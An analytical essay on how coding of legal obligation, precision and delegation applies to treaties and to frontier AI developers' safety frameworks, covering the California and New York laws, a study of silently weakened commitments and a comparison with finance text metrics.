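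Northern Ireland illustrates how the protocol could have this effect. Local groups asked the committee to investigate, and in 2018 it reported that the region's abortion restrictions violated the convention. In 2019 the UK Parliament passed a law requiring the government to carry out the report's recommendations, and abortion was decriminalised there later that year.

Poland is a counterexample. It ratified the protocol in 2003, and women's participation was still just above the threshold in 2020, at 0.73. But that year its constitutional court removed one of the few remaining grounds for legal abortion.

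The statistical evidence is weaker than the Paris evidence because states choose whether to ratify. A government that already plans to liberalise its laws may also ratify the protocol, especially if women's groups are pressing for both. Matching adjusts only for differences the researchers measured. Gaudio and Welch report that an unmeasured difference would have to be fairly large to overturn the result, but the difference in political support for women's rights could easily be that large.

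The regressions also rely more on differences between countries than on changes within each country after it ratified. In the results, more democratic countries had less liberal abortion laws, which Gaudio and Welch attribute partly to post-communist states, whose laws tend to be more permissive. Similar historical differences could affect the estimate for the protocol.

Even if the protocol changes policy, the study cannot show which dimension is responsible. Gaudio and Welch argue that ratification raises all three. Delegation rises most obviously, because the committee gains new powers. Precision rises mostly because the committee then interprets the convention, which never uses the word "abortion". The committee publishes some of its interpretations for every party to the convention, so states that have not ratified the protocol also get part of the added precision.

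### Which dimensions have evidence behind them

The three studies vary different things and measure different outcomes:

| Study | What varies | What the outcome measures |
|---|---|---|
| Linos and Pegram | Firm, flexible or no wording on each safeguard | Institutional design: safeguards at an institution's founding |
| Wallace | Obligation, precision and delegation, separately | Public opinion: Americans' support for torture |
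| Gaudio and Welch | Ratification of the protocol, at different levels of women's participation | Policy: grounds for abortion in national law |

The best evidence that wording changes conduct concerns the strength of individual provisions. Governments adopted features that the Paris Principles said a national human rights institution "shall" have far more often than features it "may" have, and the drafting history makes it unlikely that the "shall" features were simply the easier ones to adopt. This finding covers what governments write into their own laws, which is a real but fairly easy form of compliance.

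There is much less evidence that an instrument's legal status matters. Wallace found that obligation had little effect on opinion, but opinion is a weak test because legal status should work mainly through courts, lawyers and other governments. The Paris Principles influenced governments without being binding, but Linos and Pegram, who studied them, had no binding version for comparison.

The only effect of precision with clear experimental support is its influence on opinion. Chayes and Chayes may well be right that precision also improves compliance, but neither of the other studies isolates its effect. Delegation's influence on opinion has the same experimental support, and the protocol study adds some evidence that delegation affects policy where domestic groups are active.

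Outside pressure probably matters in all of these cases. The network that graded human rights institutions gave governments a reason to adopt the firm safeguards, and women's groups in Northern Ireland brought their complaints to a committee with the power to investigate. Firm wording helps outside groups because it makes a failure easier to prove. To find out how much firm wording achieves without outside pressure, researchers would need to compare firm provisions that differ only in whether anyone checks compliance.

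## What coding shows about frontier AI safety frameworks

In January 2026, California began requiring the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. Developers had been publishing these frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so researchers can now study similar promises with and without legal force.

In most frameworks, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then promises to test whether its models have reached a threshold, and to take certain precautions if one has.

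### From Seoul to the current versions

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a draft that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a larger group of companies voluntarily committed to publishing their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had done so and names six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, but that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

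A framework differs from a treaty or contract because the developer writes it alone. The terms don't require anyone else's acceptance, and no one else becomes a party who could enforce them. The developer can also change the text whenever it likes, whereas a state needs other states' agreement to amend a treaty.

The selection problem is worse when a framework has a single author. Treaty negotiators often disagree about which promises should be firm, but a developer can write "will" for what it already does and "may" for anything that might prove burdensome. A high share of firm provisions is therefore weak evidence that a framework constrains the developer.

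Coders have to record exactly which file they read, because developers revise their frameworks often and a version number does not always identify a single text. Anthropic was on its ninth numbered version by July 2026. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta used one to narrow its framework's scope, which no longer included models that match the most advanced ones without exceeding them.

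### What the new laws add

California's SB 53 sets out its main duties in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reprinted by Public.Law. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, such as thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators.

New York's equivalent bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), uses the same phrase but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". It applies these duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

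The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice works less directly. The EU AI Act creates the legal duties, and a developer can sign the Code as a way of showing that it meets them. The table gives the Code's rules on revision as Zhu describes them:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published in 2025 |
| Regular review | Every year | Every year | At least every twelve months |
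| After a revision | Publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days, if the change is material | Same as California | Write a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days |
| Breach of the developer's own framework | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Consequences depend on the AI Act |

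These laws change the obligation code for the whole document. Before 2026 a framework was a voluntary policy, which put it low on Abbott and colleagues' obligation scale. A framework published under SB 53 is binding in California because the statute requires the developer to follow the framework. The same text may still be voluntary elsewhere, or for a company too small for the law to cover, so coders need to record legal status by developer, place and date.

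They also need to check which document the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, with revision rules that closely follow SB 53, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. If the compliance framework is what satisfies the statute, promises made only in the older policy may still be voluntary. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, separate from its Preparedness Framework.

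Within a binding framework, the wording of each provision still determines what the developer owes. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its highest capability thresholds, while xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Under a duty to comply, OpenAI would face serious legal trouble if it continued development after reaching such a threshold, while xAI could leave its system running without breaching the sentence quoted here.

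The statutes also give developers discretion. Both states require a developer to review its framework every year but to update it only "as appropriate". California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" the use of outside evaluators, so a company might well satisfy that item by writing that it consults them when it sees fit. That answer would be harder to defend in New York, which requires detail. The California legislature's stated aim was "to create more transparency", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The law mostly leaves developers to decide how strict their promises should be.

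Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer implements or complies with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule can apply even to sentences without a modal verb such as "must". A developer that writes "we test every model before release" and then stops testing may be in breach.

A law that fines companies for breaking their commitments gives them a reason to make weaker ones. The fines are small ($1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer under New York's definition), but lawyers might still prefer to write "may" instead of "will". Zhu's data don't show an increase in weakening so far. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72% in revisions after it. With only twelve revisions from seven companies, this comparison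 cannot rule out an effect in either direction.

New York cannot penalise a breach until 2027. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework under California law. Court rulings on that point could make vague provisions more specific, as tribunals did for the duty to protect the marine environment.

### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu's *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, is the most detailed application of legal coding to these documents. Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers. Seven of the developers had released at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced twelve revisions in full, commitment by commitment. This produced 710 commitment instances, with a promise counted more than once if it survived several revisions.

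The codebook ranks the strength of a commitment on four rungs:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a practice described in the present tense
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

The third rung is hard to interpret. "We may pause training" and "we may release the model" both contain "may", but in the first the developer does not commit to a precaution, and in the second it keeps the freedom to take a risk. A codebook should therefore also record whether the permitted action makes the model safer.

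Strength is only one of six dimensions on which Zhu looked for change. A change is material if it alters any of these:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who must act, including any outside party
- the strength of the obligation
- how much the developer discloses, and to whom
- the consequence of a test result

Zhu reports that most material changes are to scope, actor or consequence. A program that tracked only modal verbs would miss them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its unilateral promise to pause training. The new text still contained "will delay", but the commitment applied only while the company believed it had a significant lead over competitors.

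The table gives the results for each revision. The last two columns show the share of changes that a reader could not fully identify from the developer's account of the revision, and the share that the account did not mention even in general terms.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced | Not announced at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
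| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

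Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 commitments, which accounts for 75% of the material changes to existing commitments. That share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out, so no single developer is responsible for it.

However, the 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. The lower figure is not necessarily better, because some additions may replace what a developer removed. But a reader who sees only the 75% could easily conclude that the frameworks are shrinking. Meta's 2026 revision, for example, added 57 commitments and weakened 11.

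Two coding rules also raise the share. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counts as weakened, though excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share to 70%. A commitment that moved to a companion document counts as a loss, which is questionable if the companion has legal force, since the commitment may have become more binding. There were only eight such cases, so they barely affect the total.

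### What developers announced

Across the eight revisions with an account, developers fully announced 36% of material changes, partly announced 34%, and did not mention 30%. The partial announcements usually named a type of commitment that had changed without specifying how. Zhu's main figure of 64% combines the partly announced and unmentioned changes.

The 64% overall rate of unannounced material changes excludes xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. The exclusion makes sense when measuring how complete the accounts are, but it makes the industry look more open. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as unannounced would raise the rate to 71%.

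Developers failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. They failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings at all, so most of the gap in full announcement came from vaguer descriptions of weakenings. Zhu's significance test for that gap (*p* = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes in one revision share authors and a changelog. Better evidence is that weakenings were fully announced less often in seven of the eight revisions, though several of those contained only two or four strengthenings.

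Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but did not mention 27 of its 86 material changes. For five other revisions, it published a redline, a copy that marks every edit. Zhu traced one of these and found that it showed all five material changes, including two that the written accounts had not fully identified. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require a list of each material change and its direction. The proposal is sensible because the justification that California requires can explain why a framework changed without identifying which promises changed.

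### How far to trust the codes

A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding with Zhu. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a sample of 45 led to one change. All the second coders were language models as well. The same model repeated the coding three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows:

| Krippendorff's alpha | Three repeat runs, compared with one another | Two other Claude models, compared with Zhu's codes |
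|---|---|---|
| Whether a change is material | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| Type of change (weakened, added and so on) | 0.90–0.91 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Announced, partly announced or unannounced | 0.76–0.80 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

Agreement is very good in the first two rows, so the finding on weakening probably doesn't depend on which model did the coding. In the last row, the other two models' agreement with Zhu is below the usual minimum of 0.667. The coders mostly disagreed about whether a vague mention was enough to announce a change. This has a small effect on the 64% figure. On the 50-row sample, the two models' codes gave 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The 30% figure, the share of changes with no mention, depends on the boundary between a vague mention and none, which Zhu redrew during the project. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, that share fell from 53% to 30%, while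 the other figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The 64% figure is therefore probably the safer of the two to cite.

None of these checks used a model from another company. Models from one family may interpret text in similar ways, and the company that developed this family has its own framework in the data. Zhu has released the 50-row sample with its instructions, so a few lawyers could test the codes in a day or two. A separate alpha for the four-rung ladder would also help. Zhu reports agreement on whether a change is material, which combines all six dimensions, so coders could agree on that while disagreeing about how strong a particular promise is.

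### Discretion over pausing

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework once, against 65 criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework combining the companies' best provisions on each criterion would score 54%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so the low scores show how far the texts are from practice in older industries and do not measure how dangerous the companies are.

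One criterion asks whether the developer would stop development if it could not make a model safe enough. No company scored above 50%, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. The four at 50% reached it with very different wording:

| Developer | Commitment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt development at critical thresholds | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
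| Anthropic (version 2.2) | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording for models already in use |
| Meta | To stop development if precautions fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | "May" shut a system down temporarily | Leaves the decision to xAI |

xAI's sentence would be two rungs below OpenAI's on Zhu's ladder. Stelling and colleagues generally give discretionary wording lower scores, but their criterion also covers the range of situations, the trigger and the action, so a single percentage cannot show which of these a company lost points for. Researchers interested in obligation would need to read the quotations that accompany each score.

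Under Meta's wording, a model cannot "uniquely enable" an attack if a competitor's model could already enable it, so the promise may lapse because of what another company releases. Anthropic and OpenAI also included clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI could do so only under certain conditions, including making a public announcement and keeping its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A coder who recorded only the permission would miss those conditions.

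The scoring has no agreement statistic. One researcher scored three of the four parts of each framework and a second scored the governance part. Two others then reviewed the results, and the team discussed disagreements until few remained. This review and discussion probably removed mistakes, but it cannot show whether another team would reach the same scores. G42's score also needs some caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, as the researchers disclose.

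### Demands, requests and permissions

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory, which comes from the study of technology and design and describes what an object makes possible for its users. In its terms, a locked door refuses entry, while a speed bump only discourages fast driving. Coggins and colleagues classified what OpenAI's April 2025 framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses, and for whom.

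They compared the framework with 24 categories of AI risk from an existing catalogue. They found that it requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three, merely allows evaluation in the rest, and demands evaluation in none. The framework also allows OpenAI's chief executive to reject the recommendations of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, or to decide without the group.

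The scheme is useful because it records who can do what. The advisory group recommends, the chief executive decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Counting modal verbs would identify several duties here but not show that one person can override most of them.

Coggins and colleagues' conclusion that the framework demands nothing is less convincing, because it rests partly on the argument that people can work around the framework since it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of any treaty or statute on paper. They also apply this reasoning inconsistently. They treat "demand" and "refuse" as the two mechanisms that nobody can work around, yet they classify one passage of the same PDF as refusing, because it prevents the advisory group from blocking the chief executive.

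OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" risk levels because it had not used them in practice, and Coggins and colleagues also classify this removal as encouraging the release of medium-risk models. "Allows" would be a safer code, since the framework no longer has a rule about such models. Coggins and colleagues report no test of inter-coder agreement, so it is hard to know how often other readers would choose the same category.

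The law has also changed since that analysis. In 2025 it was reasonable to argue that OpenAI could ignore its framework without penalty. If a framework falls under SB 53, the statute now creates a legal duty to comply with it, which the framework could not do by itself. That duty covers only what the framework promises. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive override the advisory group, so an override would not in itself breach a duty to comply.

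### Scoring conduct against vague promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. For protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was only 17%.

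Unlike the framework studies, this one measures companies' conduct, as far as they disclosed it. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it in public gets a zero. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they did not make models that produce either.

Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. If both awarded points at about the final average rate, this level of agreement corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.51, well below the usual minimum. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. One commitment, for instance, is to work on "protecting children", with no description of what would be enough. Meta got the point for working with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some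 abuse.

This is useful evidence about precision because two careful people with the same documents often could not agree on whether a company had kept a promise. A regulator trying to prove a breach would have the same difficulty. The evidence cannot show that vague promises led companies to do less, because every company made the same promises.

### How well each dimension fits

Obligation coding transfers well to AI safety frameworks if coders record legal status separately from the strength of each provision. The new laws make this separation more important than it is for most treaties, because a framework's legal status can change overnight without any edit to its text.

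Coding for precision also works well on AI safety frameworks, which vary enough to make it worth measuring. OpenAI defined one threshold as achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Others used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds.

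But Koremenos's coders asked how easy it would be to recognise compliance, and for frameworks the answer depends on who is checking. OpenAI's staff could check the threshold against internal records, while outsiders would have to rely on what the company published. A coder should therefore record separately whether a provision is exact and who can observe the facts it depends on.

Coders need a checklist to measure how complete a safety framework is, as they do for contracts. Stelling and colleagues' criteria included a commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and none of the twelve companies scored above 10% on it. A word count would miss that omission because it doesn't record which topics a framework covers.

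Delegation fits these frameworks least well. Abbott and colleagues meant delegation to third parties, such as courts and arbitrators, that get their authority from the states they judge. An AI developer usually chooses its own evaluators, decides what they may see and can reject their findings. None of the twelve frameworks contained a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.

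Some commitments are stronger. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised roughly annual third-party reviews, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve a well-documented decision to release a dangerous model. Internal bodies such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do not count as delegation because the developer appoints their members and makes the final decision, however independent those members are.

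The statutes add outside authority, but they do not require an outside evaluator to approve a model before release. New York's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, though the act gives private citizens no right to do so. A new state office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California and New York require developers to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but a developer could truthfully report that none were.

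A single delegation score would hide these differences. It is more informative to code each decision separately:

| Decision | Who normally makes it | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model crossed a threshold? | The developer | Evaluators may advise if invited |
| Are the safeguards good enough to release it? | Senior executives, sometimes subject to the board | Usually advisory |
| Did the developer follow its framework? | The developer, or an auditor it hires | State authorities can bring a case where a law applies |
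| Should the framework change? | The developer | None, though it may have to publish a justification |

The third row is where the laws have changed most. A developer that promises not to release a model until its safeguards are "adequate" may now have to defend its compliance in court. But the court would first have to decide whether the framework lets the developer define "adequate".

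## Legal coding and finance metrics tested on the same clauses

Coding frameworks clause by clause takes a lot of work. Researchers in accounting and finance have automated scores for company filings, and a program could compute them for every framework in seconds. Four of the examples Zhu used to calibrate the coding in *Silent Revision* are a good test of whether those scores would help. All four come from one revision of Google DeepMind's framework, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

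### What the finance metrics measure

Most of these metrics address the worry that a company can fill a hundred pages of an annual report without telling investors anything new about itself.

Boilerplate is wording that many companies share. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014) studied the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies outside the United States. They scored each report by the share of its words in sentences containing a four-word phrase common across reports. They used this score to detect standard language that reveals little about a particular company, and found less of it after countries made international accounting standards compulsory.

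Specificity is the number of names, amounts, percentages and dates in a text, divided by its number of words. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu introduced it in 2016 for the risk sections of annual reports. They wanted to separate companies that describe their own risks from those that list risks any company might face.

Year-over-year similarity compares a report with the previous year's. Stephen Brown and Jennifer Tucker used it in 2011 to find companies that hardly changed their discussion of results even though their business had changed. The usual version treats each text as a list of word counts. If *a* and *b* are the counts of each word in the two texts,

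similarity = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

The standard readability score is the Fog Index, which Robert Gunning published in 1952:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Feng Li applied the Fog Index to annual reports in 2008 to test whether companies with poor earnings write reports that are harder to read. *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) defines readability as how well a filing communicates information that matters for valuing the company. It criticises the Fog Index on that basis, because the index treats long words as hard to read, and many long words in filings, such as "corporation", are familiar to investors.

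Researchers who count hedging words mostly use lists that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011. One list contains weak modal words such as "may", "could" and "might", which researchers treat as signs of uncertainty in what a company tells investors.

Such scores are useful for describing large numbers of filings. For example, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that between 1996 and 2013 US annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific, and contained more boilerplate.

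### Four changes to Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025 and replaced it with *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) that September. California's law had not yet taken effect, but the EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025. Google had signed the Code of Practice, so the later version had legal weight in Europe that the earlier one lacked. The scores below cover only the two versions' wording.

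Version 3.0 changed the threshold for models that speed up AI research from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" in Version 2.0 to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu codes this as a weakening, although Google DeepMind described its definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement.

The "2x" came after "e.g.", and Zhu's codebook treats such items as illustrations, so its removal alone might not count as a material change. Losing the years is more serious, because nobody can measure the acceleration without a baseline period. The new threshold also excludes models that could accelerate AI development but have not yet done so, because version 3.0 replaced version 2.0's "can or has been used" with "has been used". Both Zhu and Stelling and colleagues discuss only the missing numbers in their notes on the threshold change.

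Another change concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are low enough. In version 2.0, a safety case "will be updated" after release through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and the sentence does not specify who decides whether an update is necessary. But version 3.0 also requires material updates to be submitted for internal review, which the old passage did not.

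Zhu records that the three internal councils named in version 2.0 became an "appropriate governance function", but the two phrases apply to different decisions. Version 2.0 gave the councils as examples of bodies that had to approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. The "appropriate governance function" approves the safety case before release, a decision that version 2.0 already left to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body".

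Version 3.0 drops the sentence about response plans. It still provides for such plans but does not require any particular body to approve them. Removing that requirement probably matters more than removing the councils' names. The names followed "such as" and were joined by "and/or", so Google DeepMind could already choose between the councils or use another body.

The last change, made in version 3.0, lets a safety case for misuse take account of the safeguards on other companies' public models, as one of five listed factors. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can argue that its own release adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues describe this as allowing "marginal risk increases relative to competitors", which is their paraphrase, though a fair one, and not the framework's wording.

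Version 2.0 had no such provision for release decisions. It did allow lower security for a model whose capabilities were much like those of widely available models, provided that those models had not contributed to severe risks. The revision extended this idea to release, a more important decision.

### Scores before and after

The scores in the next two tables are the author's illustration. They come from a single coder, without any test of inter-coder agreement.

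The legal codes rate the strength of a commitment on Zhu's four-level scale and its precision on the four grades that Koremenos's coders used for treaties. No third party has authority under any of the passages, so delegation is zero throughout. The last column instead records who makes the decision.

| Change | Strength | Precision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research threshold | Not applicable (a definition) | Somewhat precise → somewhat vague | The company, in both |
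| Safety-case updates | Top rung ("will") → third rung ("may") | Somewhat vague, in both | Not stated → not stated, with explicit discretion |
| Councils | Top rung, in both | Somewhat precise → somewhat vague | Internal bodies, with three named as examples → an unnamed internal body |
| Competitors | Top rung (present tense) → third rung ("could") | Somewhat vague, in both | The company, in both |

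For the text metrics, the councils row compares the two sentences that Zhu and Stelling and colleagues pair, even though the sentences cover different decisions. The competitors row compares the sentences on what a safety case takes into account, and includes only the new factor from version 3.0's list. The word list is the seven core words of DIMI, the measure of treaty imprecision, matched only in their exact form. The hedging words are "may", "could" and "might".

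| Change | Sentences with a core DIMI word | Names and numbers per 100 words | Hedging words | Fog Index | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research threshold | 0 of 1 → 0 of 1 | 10.0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 18.0 → 21.4 | 0.85 |
| Safety-case updates | 0 of 2 → 2 of 2 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 14.2 → 18.0 | 0.55 |
| Councils | 1 of 1 → 1 of 1 | 9.8 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 21.3 → 21.2 | 0.24 |
| Competitors | 0 of 1 → 0 of 3 | 0 → 1.4 | 0 → 1 | 14.1 → 18.0 | 0.60 |

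The old threshold has 20 words, including two numerical items, "2x" and "2020-2024", so its specificity is 2/20, or 10 per 100 words. Five of its words (25%) have three or more syllables, so its Fog score is 0.4 × (20 + 25), or 18.

The table leaves out boilerplate because it depends on what other companies have written, so it can't be calculated from a clause and its earlier version alone.

### Where specificity works

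Specificity falls to zero for the threshold and the councils, where the revision removed numbers or names. These are real losses, and a program could detect them without legal analysis.

An automated search for missing numbers would find other cases too. Until June 2026, xAI's criterion for releasing a model was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The revised framework replaced this with a general criterion with a "margin of security". Zhu reports that changes to triggers and thresholds repeatedly removed a number in this way, so the search would be worth running on every new version.

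Specificity depends on how many numbers a clause contains, not on their values. In February 2026, Microsoft changed its commitment to discuss improvements to its framework from "every six months" to "at least every twelve months". Both versions contain one time interval, so the count stays the same, and the similarity between the two sentences is about 0.90. The change doubles the longest interval allowed between discussions, and Zhu codes it as a weakening.

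The specificity score can also rise for no good reason. The competitor provision scores higher than the text it replaced because it contains the word "non-Google".

### What the counts miss

The safety-case clause is the clearest example of a weaker promise, but its count of hedging words stays at one. In version 2.0, "will" applied to updating the safety case, and a second sentence said the model's safeguards "may be updated as well". In version 3.0, "may" applies to updating the safety case, and "will" applies to a new duty to review the update internally. A program that compares only the counts finds no change, because each passage contains one "will" and one "may".

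The DIMI-style score rises from none of the sentences to both, but this increase does not measure how much weaker the clause became. Half of it comes from the word "appropriate" in the new duty, and the other half from "necessary". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) then removed "if deemed necessary" but kept "may". That sentence would again count as precise, although Google DeepMind still has no duty to update a safety case.

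The same word list shows no change for the councils, because the sentence in version 2.0 already contained "appropriate". Version 3.0 drops the three names that followed that word.

Similarity scores depend on which sentences a coder compares. The councils row scores 0.24, which suggests that Google DeepMind rewrote the sentence almost completely. But comparing version 3.0's sentence on approving safety cases with the version 2.0 sentence that covered the same decision gives a score of 0.86. Someone has to make a legal judgment about which old provision corresponds to which new one before a program can calculate a useful score.

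Ranking the four changes by similarity also doesn't show how important they are. The threshold has the highest similarity score, although it lost its starting period, its example and its coverage of models that had not yet accelerated research. A small edit can also strengthen a framework. In version 3.0, a model that has crossed a misuse threshold poses an acceptable risk "if, for example," it meets certain criteria. Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the criteria read as conditions instead of illustrations. Removing two words from a document of several thousand would hardly affect any of the scores.

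The Fog Index rises for three of the four changes, mostly because "historical" has four syllables and counts as a long word, while the dates it replaced do not. Readers probably find "historical rates" easier to read than "2020-2024 rates", but it is harder to know which years it covers.

### Why the competitor clause is hard for both

The hedging count for the competitor clause rises from zero to one because version 3.0 says that a safety case "could take into account" various factors. A coder using Zhu's ladder would record a fall in strength for the same reason. But the clause's importance doesn't depend on the word "could". If Google DeepMind had written that a safety case "will" take account of competitors' safeguards, the hedging count would be zero and the strength code would be at its highest level, but the company would have to consider its competitors' weaker safeguards every time.

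The test of acceptable risk now depends partly on what competitors release. The codes for precision and delegation do not capture this change, since the passage is about as vague as before and the company still decides. The change is one of substance, which Abbott and colleagues deliberately left out of legalization, so accurate scores for obligation, precision and delegation can miss it.

Zhu's codebook does better because it covers other dimensions besides strength. Zhu classes the competitor provision as a weakening of the link between test results and what the company must do. Clause-level reading helps here because it involves asking what the company can now do that it could not do before, a question that a coder limited to the three scales might never ask.

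### How the two approaches compare

The main difference is that finance metrics are meant to measure how much information investors get from a text, while legal coding is meant to measure what the text commits someone to do. For example, a framework might include the sentence "Acme tested Model 4 on 300 questions in Oslo in March 2026", which is very specific but doesn't commit anyone to anything. "We will never release a model that crosses the threshold" is a firm commitment, even though it contains no names or numbers.

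The same problem affects hedging. In an annual report, "sales may fall" describes an event that the company cannot fully control. In a safety framework, "models may pose severe risks" is similar, but "we may update our safeguards" describes a choice the company makes. A program that counts "may" treats a warning and an escape clause the same. Loughran and McDonald (2021) are cautious about using their lists on other kinds of text, noting in *Textual Analysis in Finance*, for example, that the lists were not designed for the language of tweets.

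Finance metrics also work best on large samples. With thousands of annual reports, misread words may largely cancel out when researchers compare averages. Zhu's corpus has frameworks from only twelve developers, and a single word can change the score for a whole clause. Boilerplate scores would be especially unstable. Suppose a phrase counts as boilerplate when at least three quarters of companies use it, and exactly nine of the twelve developers do. If one of them rewrote the phrase, it would no longer count as boilerplate, and the other eight developers' boilerplate scores could fall.

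Shared wording can also help in a legal text. If other developers follow California's wording on revisions as closely as Anthropic does, those sentences will count as boilerplate, though a regulator may find them easier to enforce than each company's own version.

Legal coding can be useful even with a small sample because each code describes a particular clause. If a researcher finds that one developer dropped a duty, that finding does not depend on what other developers did. A small sample still limits general claims, such as the claim that a new law made commitments weaker.

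Finance metrics are more reliable in that the same program gives the same score every time, but different programs may give different scores. Loughran and McDonald (2016) warn of "tripwires" in implementing textual analysis, and even the four clauses contain a few. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop would split the old threshold at "e.g.". One that counts "substantially" as a form of "substantial" would mark both versions of the threshold as imprecise. Researchers need to include these choices in their published method.

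The legal codes depend more on judgment. Another coder could reasonably call the old threshold "somewhat vague", because version 2.0 did not define a unit of "AI progress". In that case, precision would not change on a four-point scale. Coders can at least measure such disagreements and discuss them by referring to the text.

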